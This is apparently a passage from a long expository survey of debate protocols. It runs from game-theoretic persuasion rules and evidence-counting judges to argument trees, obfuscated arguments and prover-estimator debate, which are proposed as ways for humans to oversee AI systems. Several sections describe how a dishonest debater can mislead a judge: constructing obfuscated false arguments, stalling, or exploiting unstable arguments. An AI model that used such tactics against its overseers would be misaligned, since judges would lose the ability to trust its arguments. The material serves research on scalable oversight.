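The advantage of clever rules grows with the number of features. In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet looked at a single speaker with about 20 features. Suppose there are 21 and the speaker may show three. A judge who accepts any three favourable features is wrong almost half the time, because nearly everyone has three. Requiring one particular feature lowers the error to 41%, and they prove that requiring a larger fixed set only raises it. Splitting the features into seven groups of three and requiring one complete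 group gives an error of 27% by direct count, although their simulations put it at 21%. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* takes a different approach, estimating how much evidence each side had to choose from.

### Why equal arguments get unequal weight

All five reports are equally informative, yet under the best table Tuesday's report is a good reply to Monday's and Wednesday's is a useless one. Monday's report doesn't answer Wednesday's either, so neither is weaker in general, and whichever of the two comes first wins. Thursday's and Friday's reports each defeat the other, so whichever comes second wins.

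This violates what Glazer and Rubinstein call the debate consistency principle. The principle forbids a rule under which x wins when y is the reply to x, and y wins when x is the reply to y. It would hold if each argument had a fixed strength and the stronger one won, but every optimal table violates it. In an optimal table, at least two openings have a single winning reply and the other three have at most two, so there are at most 2 + 6 = 8 winning replies. There are ten pairs of days, so in at least two pairs neither day is a winning reply to the other, and whichever is raised first wins.

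The judge can infer more from debater 2's reply than its literal content by considering the replies debater 2 didn't make. Opening with Monday amounts to claiming that A has both Monday and Tuesday. Debater 2 can refute this only with Tuesday's report, so showing Wednesday's instead effectively admits that Tuesday belongs to A.

People seem to follow something like this logic. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University how to answer Tuesday's report, about 69% preferred Wednesday's to Thursday's. Another question asked students to reply to an opponent who argues that education has got worse in Bangkok. They had equally good evidence of improvement in four other capitals but time to present only one. Half of 38 students chose Manila, the nearest, and no other city got more than 21%. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. People apparently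 take a distant reply as a sign that the debater had nothing closer. The students were predicting what would persuade, so their answers don't show how judges decide.

The best table is too strange for anyone to use in ordinary conversation, so in an expository note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein look for the best rules that people can state simply. Requiring the reply to be about the day before or after the one in the opening leads to five mistakes. If the judge can only distinguish the two parts of the week, the best sequential rule requires a reply from the same part as the opening and leads to seven mistakes, compared with four for the one-speaker rule that uses the same two parts. A second debater therefore helps in this model only if the judge can follow a sufficiently detailed rule.

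### Does the judge have to commit?

A judge who has announced a persuasion rule may want to break it after hearing the arguments. Under the best table this needn't happen, for example if the debaters play as follows. Debater 1 opens with the first day that has no winning reply, or with A's first day if no such day exists. Debater 2 gives the first winning reply, or B's first day if there is no winning reply.

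If the judge hears Monday and then Wednesday, A must have Monday and Tuesday and B must have Wednesday. Four possible weeks fit this exchange, and A has the majority in three of them, so the judge chooses A. If the judge hears Monday and then Tuesday, debater 1 evidently had no winning opening. Five possible weeks fit, and A has the majority in only one. Both exchanges contain the same literal evidence, one day for each channel, but the judge's belief that A has the majority is 75% after the first and 20% after the second.

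So the best table is an equilibrium even if the judge is free to decide afterwards. The problem is that there are other equilibria. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a particularly natural one, similar to the list in Fishman and Hagerty's model. Debater 1 shows the first day that favours A. Debater 2 shows the next day that favours B or, if no later day does, the first day that favours B. The judge infers that any days a debater skipped favour the other side, counts the known days and gives ties to A.

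| Reports shown | Weeks that fit | Verdict | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, then Tuesday | 8 | A | 4 |
| Monday, then Wednesday | 4 | A | 1 |
| Tuesday, then Wednesday | 4 | B | 1 |
| Tuesday, then Thursday | 2 | A | 1 |
| Anything else | 14 | the correct one | 0 |

This leads to seven mistakes, six of them in favour of A. Channel A wins even the week in which it has only Monday. After hearing Monday and Tuesday, the judge has no skipped days to draw conclusions from and is back at 1/2. Yet nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

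There is also a much worse equilibrium, in which the debaters pick at random among their favourable reports and the judge chooses B unless debater 2 has nothing to show. When both have spoken, the judge's belief is always 1/2, so choosing B is reasonable. The debaters have no reason to pick more carefully because their choices don't affect the verdict. This gives 15 mistakes, as many as the naive judge makes. If the judge announces the best table and the debaters believe it, they will play accordingly and there will be three mistakes. If they don't believe it, the outcome depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

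More generally, when a single party wants a yes and the judge must say yes or no, there is always an equilibrium as good for the judge as the best rule announced in advance, as Ben-Porath and colleagues explain. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, add that in the worst equilibrium the judge may be right only half as often. They also show that no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than half the best possible accuracy in general, unless P = NP, which would make every problem with quickly checkable solutions quick to solve. A judge can get half by ignoring the evidence and always giving the verdict that was more likely beforehand. For several parties, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, identify a class of problems in which the judge again doesn't need to commit to a rule in advance.

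A judge may need to commit to a rule in advance when the verdict isn't just yes or no. In an example from the 2025 survey, a party has a value between 1 and 1,000 and wants the judge to name as high a number as possible. The judge cares only about naming the exact value. The value 1,000 is twice as likely as any other and is the only one a party can't prove. A judge who hears no proof will guess 1,000, so nobody proves anything, and the judge is right with probability 2/1001. If the judge can promise to answer 0 when there is no proof, everyone who can prove their value will do so, and the judge is right with probability 999/1001. But a judge who hears no proof would then prefer to break the promise and say 1,000.

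### Two debates without mistakes

Glazer and Rubinstein mention two debates that always produce the correct outcome. Both relax the rule that debaters may only show reports that favour them.

In the first game, debater 1 names three days and claims, without proof, that they all favour A. Debater 2 wins by showing that one of them favours B. If A has the majority, debater 1 can name three days that do favour A, and debater 2 can't refute any of them. If A doesn't, any three days include at least one that favours B, which debater 2 can show the judge. The judge sees at most one report and always reaches the right verdict.

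This takes so little reading because debater 2 knows which days are false and can go straight to one. Without an opponent, the judge could pick two of the three named days at random and ask debater 1 for those reports. A debater with only two favourable days would then name both, add a false one, and get away with it one time in three. There are ten such weeks, so this rule makes 3⅓ mistakes on average, which is still better than the best one-speaker rule without claims. Ben-Porath and colleagues credit Glazer and Rubinstein's later work with the discovery that random requests can help in this way.

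A judge can learn the truth by letting one side make a claim and the other try to refute it, even when the evidence is very weak. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives the example of two lawyers who disagree about the size of a loss. Lawyer 1 wants a high figure and lawyer 2 a low one. Lawyer 2 can prove only one figure wrong, and lawyer 1 has no evidence. Lawyer 1 names a figure, and the judge accepts it unless lawyer 2 refutes it. If lawyer 2 does refute it, the judge accepts lawyer 2's own figure instead. If lawyer 1 exaggerates, lawyer 2 will refute the claim and name something low. Lawyer 2 can't refute the true figure, so lawyer 1 names it. The judge doesn't need to know the range of possible losses, or even which lawyer wants what. But lawyer 1 must go first, because lawyer 2 has to know which figure to refute.

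In Glazer and Rubinstein's second debate, nobody makes unproven claims, but debater 1 may open with a report that favours B. The reply that debater 2 needs then depends on whether debater 1 has claimed the day or conceded it:

| Day | If debater 1 claims it for A, debater 2 must show | If debater 1 concedes it to B, debater 2 must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Tuesday or Wednesday | Tuesday, Wednesday or Friday |
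| Tuesday | Wednesday or Thursday | Wednesday, Thursday or Monday |
| Wednesday | Thursday or Friday | Thursday, Friday or Tuesday |
| Thursday | Friday or Monday | Friday, Monday or Wednesday |
| Friday | Monday or Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday or Thursday |

Allowing concessions gives debater 1 ten possible openings instead of five. There are ten possible sets of three days, so five openings are too few to give each set its own, which is why even the best ordinary table has to make mistakes. With concessions, each set has its own opening. Claiming Monday amounts to saying that A has Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and conceding Monday amounts to saying that A has Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. Either way, debater 2 can win exactly when one of the three days favours B.

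The best ordinary table wrongly gives B the week in which A has Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In that week, debater 1 can now concede Thursday, and debater 2 can't answer, because he would have to show Monday, Wednesday or Friday and has none of them.

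## Deciding by which side has more evidence

When each side has more evidence than the judge has time to hear, both can easily fill their time, so the judge can't tell from this which side has more. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Alexander Heckett and Vincent Conitzer work out how the judge may still be able to find out.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages mostly went with higher or lower economic productivity. The politician has a list of 200 historical periods in various countries and believes that 40 of them contain an increase. Productivity moved one way in 32 of these cases and the other way in eight, but the politician doesn't know which direction was more common. Two economists know every case. One argues that productivity rose and the other that it fell. Each submits four cases and the politician checks all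 eight. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses.

Both economists can always find four good cases, but the one with 32 can choose among 35,960 sets of four, and the one with eight among only 70. If the politician announces a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with more cases is more likely to satisfy it, even though name length has nothing to do with wages.

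### Scenarios, actions and policies

In the model, a scenario specifies which actions each debater can take and which debater should win. The judge knows the probability of every scenario but not which one is real. An action is a complete submission, such as a set of four cases, and a debater can always submit nothing. The judge first commits to a policy that sets each debater's chance of winning for every possible pair of submissions. The debaters then submit at the same time.

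Heckett and Conitzer define three classes of game. In a common knowledge debate game, each debater knows what the other could submit, and some mistakes may be worse for the judge than others. A common knowledge *distinguishing* debate game is a special case in which each debater is equally likely to be the one who should win and all mistakes are equally bad, so the policy's error is the chance that the wrong side wins. A private information distinguishing debate game is the same except that the debaters may not know each other's options.

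A debate with several rounds also fits the model if an action is a full plan for answering whatever the opponent might say. The number of possible plans can be enormous, though. The judge also can no longer choose every entry in the policy freely, because two plans that differ only in their answer to something the opponent never said look the same to the judge.

### When the debaters know each other's options

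The economists are experts on the same history, so we can assume that each knows what the other has. The politician can then draw up a policy at random:

1. For each economist separately, go through all 64.7 million sets of four periods and highlight each set with a probability of 0.45%.
2. For every pair of highlighted sets, one for each economist, toss a coin to decide which beats the other.
3. Let a highlighted set beat any set that isn't highlighted. If neither economist submits a highlighted set, toss a coin.

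The politician publishes the result before the debate. The right side will have about 162 highlighted sets to choose from, and the wrong side will usually have none. If the wrong side has one, the right side needs only one of its sets to have won the coin toss against it. If the wrong side has five, each of the right side's sets has a 1/32 chance of having beaten all five, so at least one of the 162 almost certainly has.

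| Highlighted sets the wrong side has | How often this happens | Chance that the right side has no set that beats them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 96% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 3.6% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.37% | 0.0000002% |
| 4 | 0.028% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 0.0017% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.00008% | 8% |

Heckett and Conitzer prove that, under some policy of this kind, the politician picks the wrong economist less than 0.0035% of the time. Their general bound is loose, and adding up the cases directly gives an average error of about 0.00002%, or one in five million.

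The politician has to highlight few sets. Highlighting all of them would give the wrong side 70 sets, and the right side would almost certainly have none that beats all 70. But highlighting too few might leave the right side with nothing to submit.

### When they don't

The economist who is right can't pick a set that beats all of the opponent's sets without knowing what they are. If the economists don't know each other's sets, the judge can instead rank all the sets from both in a single random order and let the higher-ranked submission win. Each economist then does best to submit their highest-ranked set, whatever the other does.

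The two economists have 35,960 + 70 = 36,030 sets between them, and each set is equally likely to be the highest. So the wrong side wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.19%.

Most of this accuracy comes from asking for several cases at once, because the number of possible sets grows much faster for the side with more cases:

| Cases each side submits | Sets the right side has | Sets the wrong side has | Error of the ranking rule |
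| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% |
| 5 | 201,376 | 56 | 0.03% |

A politician with time for nine cases from each side wouldn't need a ranking, since only the right side has nine. A close question is much harder to decide. If the cases were split 21 to 19, ranking sets of four would pick the wrong side 39% of the time.

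In general, if the right side has r times as many options as the wrong side, the ranking rule has an error of 1/(r + 1). The error of the highlighting rule falls faster than 1/r, 1/r² or any other fixed power of 1/r. When both sides have many options and the judge highlights about the best share of them, the errors are roughly as follows:

| Ratio of options | Ranking | Highlighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
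| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 514 (the wage example) | 0.19% | 0.00002% |

No rule can guarantee a much lower error than ranking across all games with private information. Heckett and Conitzer describe a game in which the right side has all m possible actions and the wrong side has n of them, chosen at random. They prove that every policy has an error of at least n/(2m) in this game. The ranking rule's error is less than twice this bound.

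### How more arguments can hurt the right side

When the debaters know each other's options, the judge does better if the right side has more arguments, because that side can ignore any it doesn't need. With private information, extra arguments for the right side do not always help the judge, as Heckett and Conitzer show with rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose the wrong side holds one of the three items, picked at random, and the right side holds only the item that beats it. The judge announces the usual rules of the game, with a loss for anyone who submits nothing. The right side always wins, so the error is zero.

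If the right side has all three items, it can no longer work out from its own items which one its opponent has. Under the usual rules it can only guess, and with coin tosses for ties, the wrong side wins half the time. The judge can change the rules, but the n/(2m) bound means that every policy has an error of at least 1/6. A policy that ranks debater 1's rock first and debater 2's rock second can reach 1/6. If debater 1 is the right side, it always wins by playing rock. If debater 2 is the right side, rock loses only when debater 1 holds rock, which happens a third of the time. The average of 0 and 1/3 is 1/6.

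### Finding a policy without errors

Computing the error of a given policy takes time polynomial in the size of the game's description. Finding a good policy is harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that, for all three classes of game, deciding whether an error-free policy exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called SAT into a debate. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for every letter meets them all. The debate has two kinds of scenario:

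1. For each letter, there is a scenario that debater 1 should win. Debater 1 can submit either value for that letter. Debater 2 can submit the letter paired with any of the conditions.
2. For each condition, there is a scenario that debater 2 should win. Debater 2 can submit the condition paired with any letter in it. Debater 1 can submit any of those letters with the value that does *not* help to meet the condition.

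In an error-free policy, debater 1 must have a submission that always wins in every letter's scenario. These submissions assign a value to each letter. Debater 2 must also have a submission that always wins in every condition's scenario. That is possible only if the assigned value of the letter it names meets the condition. Otherwise debater 1 could submit that same value, which the policy has already made the winner against this very pair. An error-free policy therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (The policy printed in the paper lets debater 2 win a letter's scenario by submitting nothing, but making silence lose fixes this.)

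A judge who can accept a small error avoids this problem, since the two random constructions need no search. When some error is unavoidable, the best policy may also have to decide some verdicts at random. In one example with five scenarios, a policy that decides some verdicts by coin toss has an error of 5%, while every policy that doesn't has an error of at least 5.6%.

### A table with 65 million rows

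The politician's policy, written out in full, is a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns, which makes about 4 quadrillion verdicts. The highlighting rule requires far less storage. Each economist has about 290,000 highlighted sets, so the politician has to record about 85 billion coin tosses, which would fit into 11 gigabytes. The ranking rule requires only a list of 129 million entries.

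A judge could avoid even the list by announcing a short formula that gives every possible submission a random-looking number. Computer scientists have long used this idea to test whether a set is large. *Lecture 20* (2025), from a course at the University of Illinois Chicago, covers a method by Goldwasser and Sipser in which a checker picks a random formula and a random target number. Someone who claims to have a large set must then show a member whose number matches the target. If each set of four cases has a 1-in-35,960 chance of matching, the economist with 32 cases can produce a match at least half the time, and the one with eight at most 0.2% of the time. Repeating the test with new formulas makes it more reliable. The test also works on one economist alone, so the judge doesn't strictly need an opponent to learn how much evidence a side has.

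The debaters have to search for the highest-ranked set of cases they can submit. An economist with 32 cases can try all 35,960 sets on a computer in an instant. But suppose one side has 1,000 cases, the other has 200, and each must submit ten. Even the side with 200 has about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible sets, far more than it could try in practice. If each side can try only a billion, the highest-ranked set tried is equally likely to come from either side, so having more evidence is no longer an advantage. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to write large policies concisely and when debaters would respond to them well.

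The judge also has to know in advance what counts as a possible argument. This is easy for a list of historical periods but not for free text. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 legal submissions and agreed on the number for only one submission. One consistently found fewer arguments because they defined an argument more broadly. If a debater can split one argument into five, the number of possible arguments is a poor measure of the evidence.

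### When misleading facts outnumber telling ones

The low errors all depend on the correct side having more options. In the wage example, the correct side has more by definition, because the politician is asking which kind of case is more common. For most questions, the number of supporting facts is only an indication of the truth.

The used car had 100 passed checks worth 0.1 each and three warning signs worth 1.0 each. A judge who weighed two facts from each side wrongly thought it was probably faulty. Counting works much better here. If each side presents two facts, the right side can choose from 4,950 pairs and the wrong side from three, so the ranking rule has an error of only 0.06%.

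Suppose another car has passed 32 checks and has eight warning signs of the same strengths. If the judge starts at even odds, the evidence adds up to 3.2 − 8 = −4.8, so the car has less than a 1% chance of being sound. Yet the side that calls it sound has 32 facts against eight, as in the wage example. With four facts from each side, the ranking rule picks this wrong side 99.8% of the time. A judge who weighed those four facts from each side would end at 0.4 − 4 = −3.6 and correctly conclude that the car is probably not sound.

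Reversing the rule so that the *lower*-ranked submission wins wouldn't help, since the side with more options is also more likely to have the lowest-ranked one. Considering only warning signs would give the right answer for the second car and the wrong one for the first. A judge who knows how strong each kind of fact is could use random formulas to estimate how many checks the car has passed and how many warning signs it has, and then weigh the totals. This would get both cars right, but the judge would need to know much more than simple counting requires.

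The same assumption is more explicit in other models that rely on counting. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) describes an expert who may be honest or may want a particular decision, and who can hide arguments but not invent them. All arguments are equally important, and the expert may show as many of them as they like. If the judge knows which decision a biased expert would want, in the most informative equilibria the judge considers only the number of arguments for that decision, unless the report is very balanced. This number is reliable because both kinds of expert show every argument they have for that decision. A biased expert also shows some arguments against it to look honest, but the judge can't infer from these how many more the expert is hiding.

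Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for US federal juries, the weight of the evidence on a fact depends on how believable the witnesses are, not necessarily on how many testify about it.

People who aren't paying much attention seem to go by the number of arguments anyway. Researchers writing for the Rotman School of Management describe earlier findings that such people were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, however weak the arguments were. Attentive people were persuaded more by nine strong arguments than by three strong ones, but less by nine weak arguments than by three weak ones. In the legal experiments, the number of arguments significantly affected win rates in eight of the 20 language-model judge set-ups. Five of the eight favoured the side with more arguments and three the side with fewer. These judges were responding to the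 number of arguments they saw, whereas Heckett and Conitzer's rules hold that number equal and test how many a side could have submitted.

Irving and colleagues wanted quantity to matter much less. In their proposal, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. They acknowledge that this is harder to apply when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because the others may still be convincing after one fails.

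## Argument trees: challenging claims instead of listing facts

In a feature debate, debaters only report single true facts. These contain no flaws to expose, so a rule that lets one exposed flaw decide the debate can't apply. In ordinary arguments, people make larger claims, for example that a program works, and go into detail only where somebody disagrees.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an argument of this kind in their work on prover-estimator debate. A programmer has written a long change to a program, and a reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a function from an outside library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library.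 The judge can look up the version, even though they could never have followed the whole program.

A debater breaks a claim into sub-claims, and each of those into further sub-claims, until the judge can check the last ones directly. Together the claims form an argument tree, and the disputed ones form one path through it. With ten sub-claims per claim and six levels, the tree ends in a million checkable claims, but the judge follows six steps and checks one. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose it.

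The debaters also have to stick to one line of argument. In the holiday example, Alice recommended Alaska and Bob countered with Bali. If Alice had then switched to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Without this rule, a debater could avoid losing by starting a new argument whenever the current one failed. The debate ends when one debater sees no way left to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, since the judge was first sure of Bali and then of Alaska.

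### Repairing the three hard kinds of question

In Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, the true answer loses on some questions. Shah went through these questions and argued that letting debaters challenge claims would fix the problem for most of them.

In the example of the machine with ten working parts, an honest debater who listed five facts could raise the judge's probability that all ten work only to 1/32. In an argument tree, the honest debater claims that all ten parts work, and the opponent has to name one that doesn't. The judge checks that part, finds that it works, and the debate ends. If a part were broken, the opponent would name it and win.

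The lamp is on when an odd number of its switches are up. Suppose it has 1,024 switches, so that a feature debate needs 1,024 arguments from the honest side. With a right to challenge, Alice says that the lamp is on, Bob says that it is off, and they proceed as follows:

1. Alice says whether the number of raised switches is odd or even in each half of the row. Her two statements have to agree with her original claim.
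2. Bob says which half she has got wrong.
3. Alice does the same for the two halves of that half, and so on.
4. After ten rounds a single switch is left, and the judge looks at it.

If Alice's original claim is false, exactly one of her two statements is false, since two errors would cancel out. Bob therefore always has a false half to point to. If her claim is true, she can tell the truth about every half, and the last switch will be as she said.

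Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes are in a range and in each half of it, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left, which the judge tests. Sixty rounds are enough for a range of a billion billion numbers.

Stalling works in a feature debate because a debater can raise a problem that looks fatal without having to claim that nobody has fixed it. With three traps that need four fixes each, the honest debater had to make 14 arguments. In an argument tree, the honest debater instead claims that both original facts are true and that no trap rules out a yes, and the opponent has to say which of these claims is false. An opponent who picks the second trap has to name a missing fix. The honest debater then shows that fix, and the opponent would lose by moving on to the third trap.

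| Question | Arguments the honest side needs in a feature debate | Steps with a right to challenge | Facts the judge checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten parts, all working | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 switches | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| Two facts, three traps with four fixes each | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The judge's prior no longer matters in any of these debates, because the judge only has to see that two halves make a whole and then look at one fact. In a feature debate, the judge had to guess the switches that nobody had shown, and a bad guess could leave the judge 98% sure of something false.

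### How far a path can reach

Shah thought debate's power came from the right to challenge claims. In a feature debate, the judge learns only the facts that the debaters reveal, so a judge with limited time can settle only questions that can be answered from those facts in that time. Shah described this limit as a drop from PSPACE to P. P contains the questions a computer can settle in time that grows polynomially with the question's size. PSPACE, which seems to be far larger, contains those it can settle with memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes.

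Irving and colleagues show how debate can settle any question in PSPACE. If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found. If Bob may reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that no reply refutes. Each further turn adds another such layer, and when the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. One example is the question of who would win a board game with a limited number of moves under perfect play. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to know the rules. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, not a forecast.

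Kovařík still expected some true claims to need too long a chain of reasoning under any rules, but without a definite format couldn't describe one. The number of facts alone is rarely the obstacle, since doubling the number of switches on a lamp adds only one step. Shah conceded that some questions don't divide as neatly.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They give two methods.

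One is a walk down the tree. The earlier question had ten alternating layers of "both of these" and "either of these", and a feature debate on it needed 32 features from the honest side. At each "both" layer, the debater who says no picks an input they claim is false. At each "either" layer, the debater who says yes picks one they claim is true. After ten moves they reach a single feature, and its value decides the debate. The judge reads ten left-or-right choices and one feature, a total of 11 bits.

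The other method, cross-examination, suits calculations with many steps in a row. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. A pointer to one of a million steps takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 in all. For a trillion steps the total is 43. (For the ten-layer question, this method gives the 13 bits mentioned earlier.)

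A debate needs at least around 20 queries to settle a question that depends on every one of a million bits of data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough for any question about that much data, however complex, but the number needed can be higher. The maximum rises slowly with the time it would take to check the debate in full. Choosing at random which bits to read hardly helps, since a judge who does so and accepts being wrong a third of the time still has to read at least 17.

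All this saves time only for the judge. Alice may have to write out a trillion steps, and Bob has to find the bad one. The results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and don't establish what happens when that power is limited.

This can matter a great deal for real AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a system may reach an answer by a short calculation that it can follow, while the version people could check is too long for it to produce. The debaters then have to find their way down a tree that neither has written out.

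### When nobody can find the flaw

All the repairs above rely on an opponent who knows where the error is. An opponent who knows only that there is an error somewhere has to guess which sub-claim to challenge. Most of the sub-claims are sound, so the guess usually leads to a part of the tree where the liar is telling the truth.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how this came up in experiments with human debaters and judges. They had already changed the rules to stop debaters from being evasive, shifting the meaning of their words, or asking the same question forever. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate, and they are so long that a random search is unlikely to find it.

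For example, suppose a number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the range that must contain the smaller factor into ten intervals, and claims that each is free of factors. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. The opponent has to guess, and the dishonest debater then divides the chosen interval into ten again. The chance that the opponent picks the interval containing the factor three times in a row is only 1 in 1,000.

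Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would succeed, because the honest debater might convince the judge that the missing factor is much harder to find than a mistake in the proof behind the test. They were more worried about physics, because for every physics question they were studying, they could apparently construct a false argument that the judge couldn't tell from an honest one. To construct one, a debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has many false statements to build on.

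The judge can't simply believe an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments were also long, and two honest trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims and a critic persuades the judge that each is only 96% likely, the judge should think the conclusion is only 29% likely.

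Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search would find them if the argument is small, or if it would take a large number of flaws to make the argument false.

### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that sub-claim. At each level, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted. At the lowest level, human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

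Suppose Alice presents ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by only 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns almost nothing.

Bob can use the same method against a sound argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. His probability for each sub-claim is again off by only 0.1, but his claim implies that the conclusion is certainly false.

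Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. In the example, ρ is 10. The first preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected the error.

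Stability matters only for true claims. When Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob can avoid losing on average, however unstable her argument is, but he may need a different reply to each way Alice might play. The proof builds his reply by repeatedly looking for a test Alice could use to tell his probabilities from the truth, then adjusting those probabilities. Nobody could carry this out, since each adjustment requires knowing the truth. The upper bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims.

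### Objecting to fragile arguments

The protocol that Li and colleagues propose handles the same stable arguments with a much simpler task for Bob. Beforehand, everyone agrees on how sub-claims combine into a conclusion, on the number of levels d, and on a limit ρ for how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her answer into sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. Combined by the agreed rule, they have to give her answer, or she loses.
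3. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice has to defend what she said about it by breaking it down in turn.
5. After d levels, a human judge checks the last sub-claim directly. Alice wins if she was right about it, and otherwise Bob wins.

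In the main example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If there is no such majority, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she counted, so his chance of picking a wrongly counted one is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the claim. A single wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He should object instead. The table shows how the sensitivity depends on the margin she claims:

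| Papers Alice counts as support, out of 99 | Fewest lies among them if the majority is against her | Bob's chance of picking one | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

In this example, the sensitivity is one divided by Bob's chance. Fractional block sensitivity extends this to any way of combining sub-claims. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, choosing the weights with the smallest sum that still gives every critical set a total weight of at least 1. That sum is the sensitivity, and Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

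This gives Bob a chance of catching a lie, even if he doesn't know which sub-claims are wrong. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. Their combined weight is therefore at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the conclusion needs one more sub-claim besides the support of most of the 99 papers, for instance that the papers all measured the same thing. Alice says that this is true and that 66 papers support her. Bob gives the extra sub-claim a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 4.9, so he checks the extra sub-claim about 20% of the time. If he picked evenly among Alice's 67 claims, he would check it only 1.5% of the time.

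### Sixty-four against a million

If Alice's original answer is false, Bob has to land on a false sub-claim at every level. His chance of this is at least 1/ρ each time, so over d levels it is at least 1/ρᵈ. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer, and one can repeat the debate until a liar is very likely to have lost at least once. With 99 sub-claims per claim and a limit of 4, the numbers are:

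| Levels | Claims at the bottom of the tree | Chance of catching a lie in one debate, at least | Debates needed to catch it 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 72 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 293 |

Each debate ends in one human check, so at three levels 293 checks can replace 970,299. If the limit were 50, to allow claims with a majority of 50 out of 99, a single three-level debate would have a 1 in 125,000 chance of catching a lie. Catching a lie 99% of the time would then take about 576,000 debates, which saves little compared with 970,299 checks.

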